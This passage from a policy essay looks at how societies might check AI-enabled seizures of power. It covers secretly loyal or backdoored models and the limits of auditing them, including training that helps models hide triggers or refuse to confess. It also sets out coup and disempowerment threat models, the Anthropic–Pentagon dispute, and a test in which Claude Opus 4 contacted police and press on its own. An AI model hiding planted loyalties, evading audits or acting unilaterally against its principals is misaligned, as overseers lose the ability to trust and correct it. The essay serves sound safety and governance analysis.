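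The developer is the most likely party to corrupt a model, but others could do it too. A state could order the developer to cooperate, or a spy on its staff could tamper with the training. Outsiders might manage a cruder attack. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behavior than loyalty to a person.

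### Can anyone find them?

Anyone who downloads a model can examine it for as long as they like, which is an advantage over hosted access. But a hidden disposition may appear only in circumstances the examiner doesn't think to test.

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When they trained the models against examples of bad behaviour, some learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better. Retraining a downloaded model is therefore not a reliable way to remove hidden behaviour.

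Looking inside the model can work better. A few months later, some of the same researchers found that a simple statistical test on these models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. They cautioned that models deliberately trained as sleeper agents might be easier to catch than models that became deceptive in other ways.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a harder test. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model questions, as a customer would. People who download a model have a level of access between these two, because developers usually publish the weights without the training data.

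*AuditBench*, published in early 2026, is closer to the problem of secret loyalties. It tested 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. One of these behaviours was a secret loyalty to a country. The AI agent that investigated the models did best with tools that only put many varied questions to them, while tools for looking inside them helped less. Its success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in, and extra training against confessing made the behaviour harder to find. This is rather discouraging for the public, because someone determined to plant a loyalty would add that training.

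In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for planted triggers in open-weight models. Models with such a trigger tend to memorise some of the text used to plant it, and the scanner uses this to detect the trigger and can sometimes reconstruct it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 200 times as large. The scanner also works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so it is less suited to detecting a loyalty that consists of giving slightly bad advice in a political crisis, where the output would vary.

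There may be no way to rule out hidden tampering completely. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain simple kinds of machine-learning model can plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect, even with the weights. Nobody has shown that this is practical for large language models. At present examiners can catch careless or simple tampering, and sometimes more, but they can't certify that a model has no secret loyalty. A clean result should therefore be more reassuring when the model comes from an amateur than when it comes from a government.

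### Several suppliers

The best reply is that the public doesn't have to trust any one model. If three suppliers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of having planted a loyalty in their models, the chance that all three had done so would be one in a thousand. They would also be unlikely to have planted the same loyalty. A union could have one company's model write its software and two others check it for flaws. If the models disagreed, the union would know that something was wrong, though not which model was at fault.

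The chances aren't fully independent. Suppliers train on much of the same public text, so a planted document can reach all of them. Many open-weight models are also modified versions of a few originals. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, showed that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data, such as lists of numbers. This generally happened only when both had started from the same original model. A union that wants independent opinions should therefore look for models with different origins, since models with different names can share one.

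Suppliers in one country also share a government. American developers could all receive the same secret order, and Chinese developers already have to keep their models' answers in line with official values. But an American who fears the US government has little reason to think a Chinese model is secretly loyal to it, and someone in China can say the same about an American model. Hamilton's advice to use one power against another works here, at least for tasks where the foreign government has nothing to gain. Asking a foreign model whether to start an uprising would be unwise, because a hostile government might want one.

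Having several AI suppliers helps more against a developer than against a state. A chief executive who corrupts one company's model can't corrupt a rival's, and the rival would be eager to expose the corruption. A state can pressure every developer in its territory, but each company it involves adds more engineers who might refuse or talk to a reporter.

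## Who would organise AI users as the states organised the militia?

A union that checks three AI models against one another may learn that one is corrupt, but it won't learn from this whether anyone else will join its strike. In 1788 people could look to their state governments to learn whether others would act with them. Hundreds of millions of people now use the same few AI models, and most of these users don't belong to any organisation that could lead them.

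### The coordination problem

Suppose a government orders ten organisations, including newspapers, unions and charities, to hand over their members' names. All ten want to refuse, but each will do so only if enough others already have, because a government can easily ruin one organisation but would struggle to ruin ten. The first will refuse even if it is alone. The second needs one other to have refused, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. The first refusal therefore leads to the second, and the refusals spread until all ten have refused.

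If the second organisation were slightly more cautious and needed two others to refuse first instead of one, the first would still refuse, but none would follow, and the government would get nine lists out of ten. The average number of others an organisation needed would rise from 4.5 to 4.6. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a similar example about a riot. It shows that you can't predict what a group will do from what its members want on average.

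Better AI might help these organisations or make no difference. If good legal advice made each of them willing to act with one fewer companion, all ten would refuse again. But if surveillance made each organisation in the original group want one more companion, none of them would start. The government also wouldn't have to frighten all ten, since it could arrest the head of the first.

An intermediate body can solve this problem by contributing fairly little. If a governor publicly refuses alongside the first organisation, two are refusing, which is enough for the next two to join, and eventually all ten do. The governor doesn't need better AI than anyone else. But everyone has to see the refusal and expect others to have seen it too.

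### Does AI make organising easier?

AI can do much of an organiser's paperwork, but there is little direct evidence that it has made movements larger or longer-lasting. There is better evidence that governments can use AI to prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of local unrest. Unrest led to more purchases, and places that had bought more then had less unrest in conditions that usually bring people out, such as good weather. The study covers cameras in one authoritarian country, so it is limited evidence of how a democracy with language models would fare.

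Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that China's censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead people to organise, including posts that supported the government. Reading everyone's messages used to take a great many people, but a language model could read them all and pick out the few people most likely to act first. The government in the example above would most want to find those people.

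Organisers can encrypt their messages and run a model on their own machine, but they also have to recruit strangers, and the police can read public appeals. AI therefore probably makes organising easier where it is legal and riskier where the government can watch anyone it chooses. Whether AI helps on balance depends heavily on the limits on surveillance, which became the subject of a serious dispute in 2026.

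### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

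On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The label would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal label followed on 3 March.

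Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the label under one of the laws. On 27 August she ruled all three unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The day after Hegseth signed the label, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

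On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the label under the other law, refused to suspend it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about a model shutting down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

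Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were enough to justify the label. But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which left only the distrust as a reason for the label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's wording suggests the law was meant for different threats.

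On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two existing rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but the government can't ban it from every agency or stop contractors from buying Claude for other work.

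### Did the resistance work?

The courts did more to protect Anthropic than to restrain the Pentagon. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time of the ban. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. If the Pentagon did want AI for mass surveillance, it lost only one supplier when Anthropic refused.

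Anthropic's restrictions were also only promises in a contract. The company can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a later version to reflect its own moral views. Judge Lin saw no evidence that it would, but here the government itself feared that an AI model might have a secret loyalty.

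Within eight days of Anthropic's lawsuit, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil-liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity had filed briefs in Washington supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But its customers behaved much like the cautious organisations in the example. More than a hundred businesses contacted it in fear or confusion, many defence contractors looked for ways to drop Claude, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The March injunction limited the damage because all of them learned at once that they could remain customers.

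The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that courts should review such decisions, but argues that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. This is a good objection to using a company as an intermediate body. Unlike Anthropic, Madison's states were elected by their citizens, which gave them a claim to lead resistance.

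The objection is weaker against what Anthropic did. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it claimed no control over what other companies sold. Declining to help is the first remedy on Madison's list, and citizens can use it without winning an election.

### States, Congress and the courts

American states still have their own laws, police and elected leaders, as they did in Madison's time. A state can regulate developers that do business in the state. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. A state could also rent compute and host open-weight models for its agencies, universities and local newspapers.

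States are much weaker against Washington, which can take over their National Guard and withhold their grants. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Federal money had helped end southern resistance to desegregation, and now the government was using it against laws that restrain AI developers. A governor can still sue and publicly refuse to comply, which may be the most useful thing a state can do for people who won't resist until someone else does.

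Congress has more power than the states but often doesn't use it. It controls the military's money, and it wrote both of the laws Hegseth relied on. One of them, passed in 2010, requires him to find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available before he excludes a supplier, and to explain the risk to congressional committees. In his letters to the committees, he didn't say which milder measures he had considered. The company had to sue to challenge him. Congress could narrow the definition of a supply-chain risk with a short amendment, but overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

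Courts have neither money nor troops, and their power depends on officials obeying them. The government complied with Lin's injunction for more than five months. Courts also publish their decisions, so a ruling can reassure everyone who is afraid to act alone. But courts have to wait for somebody to sue, and Lin made clear that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. They also tend to defer to the executive on national security. A developer can't ask for that deference, so courts are a better check on developers than on the state.

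### Foreign governments and rival developers

No American president can give orders to the French or Japanese government. But if those governments rely on American models, an American official can cut them off, as happened to allies during the Fable suspension in June. They can avoid this only by having their own models and compute. European countries have public supercomputers. But according to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, these countries divided their limited resources among so many models for different languages that none had enough compute to reach the frontier. More recent European projects have combined many languages in one model.

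Some smaller countries have a stronger hold over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could badly disrupt American AI by withholding these supplies, but it would risk severe economic damage at home and a severe American response. The threat might deter an attack on an ally. It is a poor defence against domestic surveillance in the United States, because a foreign government has little reason to risk so much to stop it.

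Allies could also negotiate a formal say over how the leading country uses AI. Forethought, the research organisation that warned of secret loyalties, suggests as a model the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it needed American help and had little to bargain with. An agreement like this lasts only while the weaker partner has something the stronger one needs.

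Rival developers have the models, engineers and compute that everyone else lacks. They can take an abusive developer's customers, hire its staff and publicise its faults, and they profit from doing so. When the abuser is a state, the same self-interest often discourages them from resisting. If the government punishes one company, its competitors can win the contract, and they also have reason to fear being next. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

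### Publicly owned AI and independent evaluators

Tan and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights is not enough to give people access, because most can't afford to run, adapt and maintain a large model. They want public money to pay for running open models as well as training them, with universities, national laboratories, nonprofits and other publicly accountable bodies in charge. One smaller precedent is the BigScience project, which trained a language model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

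A public service of this type would be a good check on developers. A hospital could use it if a company raised its prices, and no chief executive could change its terms. It would be a much worse check on the government that paid for it. An official who could order Anthropic to drop a customer could probably order a national AI service to do the same, with less chance of a lawsuit. A service run by universities or several countries together would be harder to control, but also harder to fund adequately.

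A single national project to build frontier AI would be worse still, even if the public owned it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that nobody outside the project would have comparable models to check its models for secret loyalties, and that the army and the rest of government would depend on one supplier. It acknowledges that a single project could reduce the pressure to race and make models harder to steal. On balance, it recommends avoiding one unless it is necessary to reduce such risks. If a government builds one anyway, it recommends letting several organisations sell access to the models.

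Independent evaluators such as METR control only information, and often little of it. They can test a model and warn the public, as Hamilton expected state legislatures to do. But Tan and colleagues note that a developer that gives auditors hosted access can watch what they do or cut them off. Auditors often can't confirm that they are testing the version customers use. Even with good access, they may be unable to publish what they find. METR's report on Anthropic was redacted, and a state can classify findings. An evaluator can embarrass a developer, but it needs a court, a legislature or customers to do anything more.

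### Who should hold which abilities?

Forethought's proposal sorts AI's abilities by how they could help somebody seize power and recommends giving a different group access to each category.

| Ability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, including planning, forecasting and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties, foreign governments and others | It is mostly beneficial, and a monopoly on it could help one person take power |
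| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, then more people | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them |
| Military research and weapons | No private company acting alone; several government bodies supervise | Wide release is dangerous, and so is control by one official |
| AI research | Many employees, auditors and evaluators | Nobody should be able to plant a secret loyalty that others can't detect |

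The proposal balances the risk of a coup, which Forethought thinks is most likely when a single actor has a dangerous ability, against the risk of proliferation, in which the ability reaches terrorists or hostile states. Making everything public would do the most to prevent a monopoly, but it would also make weapons research available to anyone. Sharing a dangerous ability with several trusted holders avoids a monopoly without making the ability public. Denying it to everyone can still lead to a monopoly if one insider gets past the safeguards. Forethought strongly opposes giving access to only one actor, and thinks most abilities could be public with negligible risk.

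Adding holders makes it less likely that all of them go bad but more likely that at least one does. As a rough illustration, suppose each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of going bad, either by trying to seize power or by letting the ability leak. With one holder, both risks are 10 percent. With five, the chance that all of them go bad falls to 0.001 percent, but the chance that at least one does rises to 41 percent. Adding holders is therefore a good idea for an ability that is dangerous mainly as a monopoly, such as political strategy, but a bad idea if a single leak could kill millions, as with engineered disease.

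Cyber skills are harder to place because both risks are serious. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is close to what Forethought recommended a year earlier. Defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Many open-source maintainers were still behind on repairs in November, so a head start of weeks mostly helps organisations with enough staff to use it.

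Glasswing also left one company to decide who counted as a defender. Forethought wants several parties to watch such programmes closely, in case a supposed defender exploits flaws instead of fixing them. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those partners included the National Security Agency. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and belongs to the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk. Early access for defenders probably made everyone safer from criminals, but it also gave the state a powerful model before the public had anything comparable.

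### Would a few strong holders be better than universal access?

Madison's design looks more like a few strong institutions holding frontier models than like universal access. He counted half a million armed men, but he expected thirteen state governments to decide when they would fight. A handful of developers, foreign governments and public laboratories with frontier models could resemble those states more closely than a hundred million people with laptops could. These institutions have the compute to run their models and are few enough to meet and agree on a plan.

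Those are also the conditions for collusion. Five companies that profit from keeping out newcomers may willingly support rules that only they can afford to follow. They might restrain one another while leaving the public no better off. Thirteen elected legislatures would have found it much harder to keep a secret agreement, and voters could have replaced the legislators who made it.

Capture by a government is the more serious danger. In the calculation above, five holders were safe because each went bad independently. If a president had a 5 percent chance of forcing every American company to comply through contracts, export letters and threats, then the chance of all of them failing would be at least 5 percent, however many companies there were. A sixth American developer would barely help, but a holder the president could not pressure could help a great deal.

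A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* describes how a cynical leader might use the fear of a coup to install allies who would supervise or run the AI companies, so that if anyone did seize power, it would be the leader's own side. The commenter doesn't endorse this. Another participant replies that only one group can win that way, and that it is better to team up with everyone else to prevent any coup. This is good advice for nearly everybody, but it assumes that people can coordinate.

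Capture is harder when the holders owe their positions to different people. A president can dismiss the head of an agency and ruin a company's military business, but can't dismiss a federal judge, a governor or the prime minister of an ally. Two developers, a state government and a foreign laboratory might resist capture better than ten American companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a system of this type, with many centres of power, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers. It would divide power among people, the state, companies and certain advanced AI systems. It counts these systems as a fourth actor because of what they do, without claiming that they are persons.

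They also say that their proposal relies on liberal-democratic institutions. This limits it considerably, because people most need such a check when those institutions are failing. Madison had the same problem, and relied on state governments that had officers, money and citizens' trust before any crisis began. Institutions that want to play this role for AI would need their own compute, models from more than one supplier and agreements with one another in advance. They would also need ordinary users who can use AI without the government's permission, since a governor who refuses an order can't do much if every newspaper, union and town council has already lost access to AI.

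## What happens to the check when a ruler needs fewer people?

A governor who refuses an order can stop a president only if the president needs the governor's people to carry it out. At Little Rock in 1957, Eisenhower could do without the governor of Arkansas, but he still needed soldiers who were willing to go there. Every ruler so far has needed people willing to carry out orders. AI may remove much of that need, which would weaken Madison's condition of dependence. It could also let a ruler prepare in private, which would weaken Madison's condition of warning.

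### What people supply to a ruler

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), states get three main things from their citizens. Citizens pay most of the taxes, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep them educated and productive. They staff the army, the police and the intelligence services, which can overthrow a government or stand aside while somebody else does. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its secret police. Citizens also apply the law as officials and judges, using their own judgement about what it requires.

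Oil states give some idea of what happens when one of these ties weakens. A government that lives on oil revenue can tax its citizens very little, so it has less reason to listen to them. It can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state.

Rulers find it harder to do without soldiers than without taxpayers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups succeed. Few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues, so most join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army is already behind them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a coup, even if most of the other soldiers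 prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know that their colleagues prefer it too.

Keeping power takes more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because discontent was so widespread. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this, because a ruler could use it to replace people who no longer wanted to cooperate.

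The fewer people a ruler needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose an illegal order. Suppose an order requires 500 soldiers, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing and telling a reporter. The chance that at least one of them does so is over 99 percent. If the order requires only 20 drone operators, the chance is 18 percent. A ruler can also find 20 fanatics much more easily than 500.

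### AI workers loyal to one leader

Forethought expects advanced AI to let leaders replace the people they rely on with AI systems that obey only those leaders. It estimates that by 2030 a single AI company could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Even the low estimate exceeds the 4.3 million people the federal government employed in 2008–09, including troops. Because an AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker, the estimate implies between 1 million and 10 billion copies running at once.

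The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing the human brain does. Forethought uses estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and assumes AI will need no more than the brain for the same work. Either end of the range then implies a fleet performing about 10^23 operations a second. That is roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at peak speed, or nearly 30 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled every year, it would reach that size in about two and a half years.

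The assumption about the amount of compute is therefore easier to accept than the assumption that AI will outperform top human experts, for the same amount of computation, at everything a ruler needs. Forethought extends its argument to physical work, citing a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in early 2025 and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots must still improve a lot before they can match people at every task.

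These workers wouldn't automatically be loyal to one person. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law, especially in an army. But a head of state is often also the commander-in-chief, which gives them a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurrying to keep up with a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Davidson thinks existing law might allow this. He says American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them for a coup.

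Davidson suggests that 10 percent of military robots being disloyal to the Constitution would be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Setting robots to stay neutral would therefore help whoever moved first, even though it sounds safe.

The head of an AI company likewise depends on staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested. The employees had this influence because neither company could build its products without them. In Forethought's scenario for a company, AI systems replace the senior engineers, and managers require the systems only to obey the law because further ethical limits would slow the work. The systems would then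 agree to build a secret loyalty into the next model, as long as no law forbade it.

### Losing influence without a coup

Forethought's argument depends on somebody wanting to seize power, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments automate because rival governments do. Each decision may be sensible. Elections continue and public services may even improve, but ministers increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Protests achieve less because the state needs less cooperation and can predict unrest.

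Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, since companies can spend their profits from AI on influencing governments and public opinion. Even the people nominally in charge might lose control, because AI would be doing too much work too quickly for anyone to oversee. Training each AI system to do what its designers intend would therefore not be enough to prevent the problem.

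In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more on what powerful people have a reason to pay for. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse governments. If AI does the work, they argue, governments and companies will gain little by investing in people. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop industries that need its people because its oil will eventually run out, but governments that rely on AI face no such deadline.

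Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had begun if rich countries' budgets started to look like those of oil producers, with AI companies in place of oil. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's gets about 75 percent. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, corporate taxes averaged 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

Norway is also the best counterexample. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. Good institutions can evidently keep a government honest when it has a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. But most of Norway's revenue still comes from elsewhere, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people. Drago and Laine add that few countries have institutions as good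 as Norway's.

Fear of revolt is a third possible protection, and the one most like Madison's militia. Drago and Laine cite research finding that several Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. They doubt that such a threat would work against a state with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every plot early and use cheap armed drones against the rest. They also point out that, even without AI, a regime that makes concessions out of fear can return to repression later.

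| Argument | What goes wrong | Does anyone plan it? | What happens to the people in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A leader replaces people who might refuse with AI that won't | Yes | One person or a small group takes control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition pushes institutions to hand over work and decisions to AI | No | They may lose control as well |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies stop gaining from investment in people | Not necessarily | They probably keep control, at least for a while |

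These differences affect which remedies could work. Training AI to refuse illegal orders directly addresses Forethought's worry, but it does little about the other two, because an AI that obeys the law can still replace taxpayers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI has kept improving since 2025. The loss of power is less certain, because people who lose their jobs can still vote to tax AI companies or slow automation. They would have to do this before elections stopped influencing policy, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the change would be too gradual for people to notice when this was happening.

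### How far has this gone?

The United States is automating more of its armed forces. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

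A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) describes the team's plan, dated 30 November, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't provide it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

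Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which an English army with longbows beat a larger French one, to make a point about cheap drones defeating expensive weapons. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. Orwell also counted the longbow among the cheap, simple weapons that gave ordinary people a chance, but here the state is buying the cheap weapons. Agincourt is also an awkward precedent for arguments like Madison's, which rely on citizens outnumbering an army.

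The Autonomous Warfare Command will still need people. Hegseth also announced new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). These troops can refuse an order just as an infantryman can, but the same amount of force may require fewer of them. Forethought thinks an army could become dangerous long before it was fully automated, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

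It is hard to say how autonomous the military's weapons are. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but any such rules depend on how the term is defined.

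Automation is moving faster inside the leading AI companies. By October, OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of the short research tasks it gave them, though people still had to decide what to study and whether to believe the results. If the trend continues, researchers who threaten to resign will worry their employer less than they did in 2023.

AI depends on a great deal of physical work. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people. Others build data centres, run power plants and repair transmission lines, and robots can't yet do most of these jobs. A ruler who lost all these workers' cooperation could keep using existing chips for a while, but only if somebody kept the electricity running.

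But a ruler would need only some of the population for this. Oil states also need people to extract the oil, and this has rarely given everyone else much influence, because a government can pay a small workforce well and watch it closely. This doesn't always work. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978, stopped most of the country's production and helped bring down the shah. Power-plant operators and chip engineers might one day have similar leverage, but most of the chip engineers live in Taiwan and are unlikely to strike over a dispute between Americans and their government.

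### Would anyone notice the preparations?

Madison counted on people seeing an army coming, and Forethought agrees that raising a large force today is slow and almost impossible to hide. It thinks AI could change this by designing weapons and running factories without human workers. A company could openly build factories for general-purpose robots and convert them to weapons only when somebody challenged it. Forethought therefore wants governments to supervise factories based on what they could produce, regardless of what their owners intend.

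Training a frontier model also leaves visible signs. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and Epoch AI can estimate how many chips each developer has. But chips reveal much less about their owner's plans than soldiers do. The same chips could be running a model that answers customers' questions or one that works out how to get round the courts, and outsiders couldn't tell which. A developer may also keep its most capable model to itself.

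A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to regularly send the state's emergency-services office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of frontier models. The public has no right to see these summaries. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a chief executive who was secretly making a model personally loyal might have nothing to report.

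The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what Madison had in mind. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a training-compute threshold, which can be before the model is finished. But it's hard to tell from a model's size what its owner will do with it. The Act may still give some warning about a developer, though one that never offered the model in Europe could argue that the duty didn't apply. It may give almost no warning about a state, because it exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes.

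Employees are a better source of warning, because they can see what a company or an army is doing. California's law protects those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and other laws protect workers who report crimes. An engineer in a different job who noticed that a new model favoured the chief executive might not be covered by either, since secretly training a model to be loyal may not be illegal. Forethought recommends comprehensive protection for whistleblowers, with secure ways to report. This would help now, but if AI carries out a plan, there may be no human witnesses to protect.

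Forethought also proposes regularly telling several groups what the models can do, who is using them and how much compute each use takes. The groups would include government officials, legislators from all the major parties and many of the company's employees. Including the opposition matters most when the danger comes from a president, who can order officials, but not the other party, to keep quiet.

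### Could AI refuse instead?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it might also be able to refuse orders as they did. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its model Claude should behave. The constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them, and asks Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic requests it. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society is one of the few things it forbids absolutely. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

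OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The version it published in late 2025 covers coups in less detail, but it rules out using the company's models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

Neither company wants its models to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. This is understandable after Claude Opus 4 wrote to the police and the press in tests, but it means an AI official might refuse to help with a coup and not tell anyone. Forethought would make an exception and have AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

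AI refusal also differs from human refusal because copies of a model tend to make the same decision. Soldiers each decide for themselves, so a plotter can't be sure of all of them. If the model's training has worked, every copy will refuse, and nobody can bribe or frighten a few into changing sides. If the training has failed, every copy may obey. A leader with private access to the model could also try thousands of justifications on it until one succeeded, which a general can't do with real soldiers.

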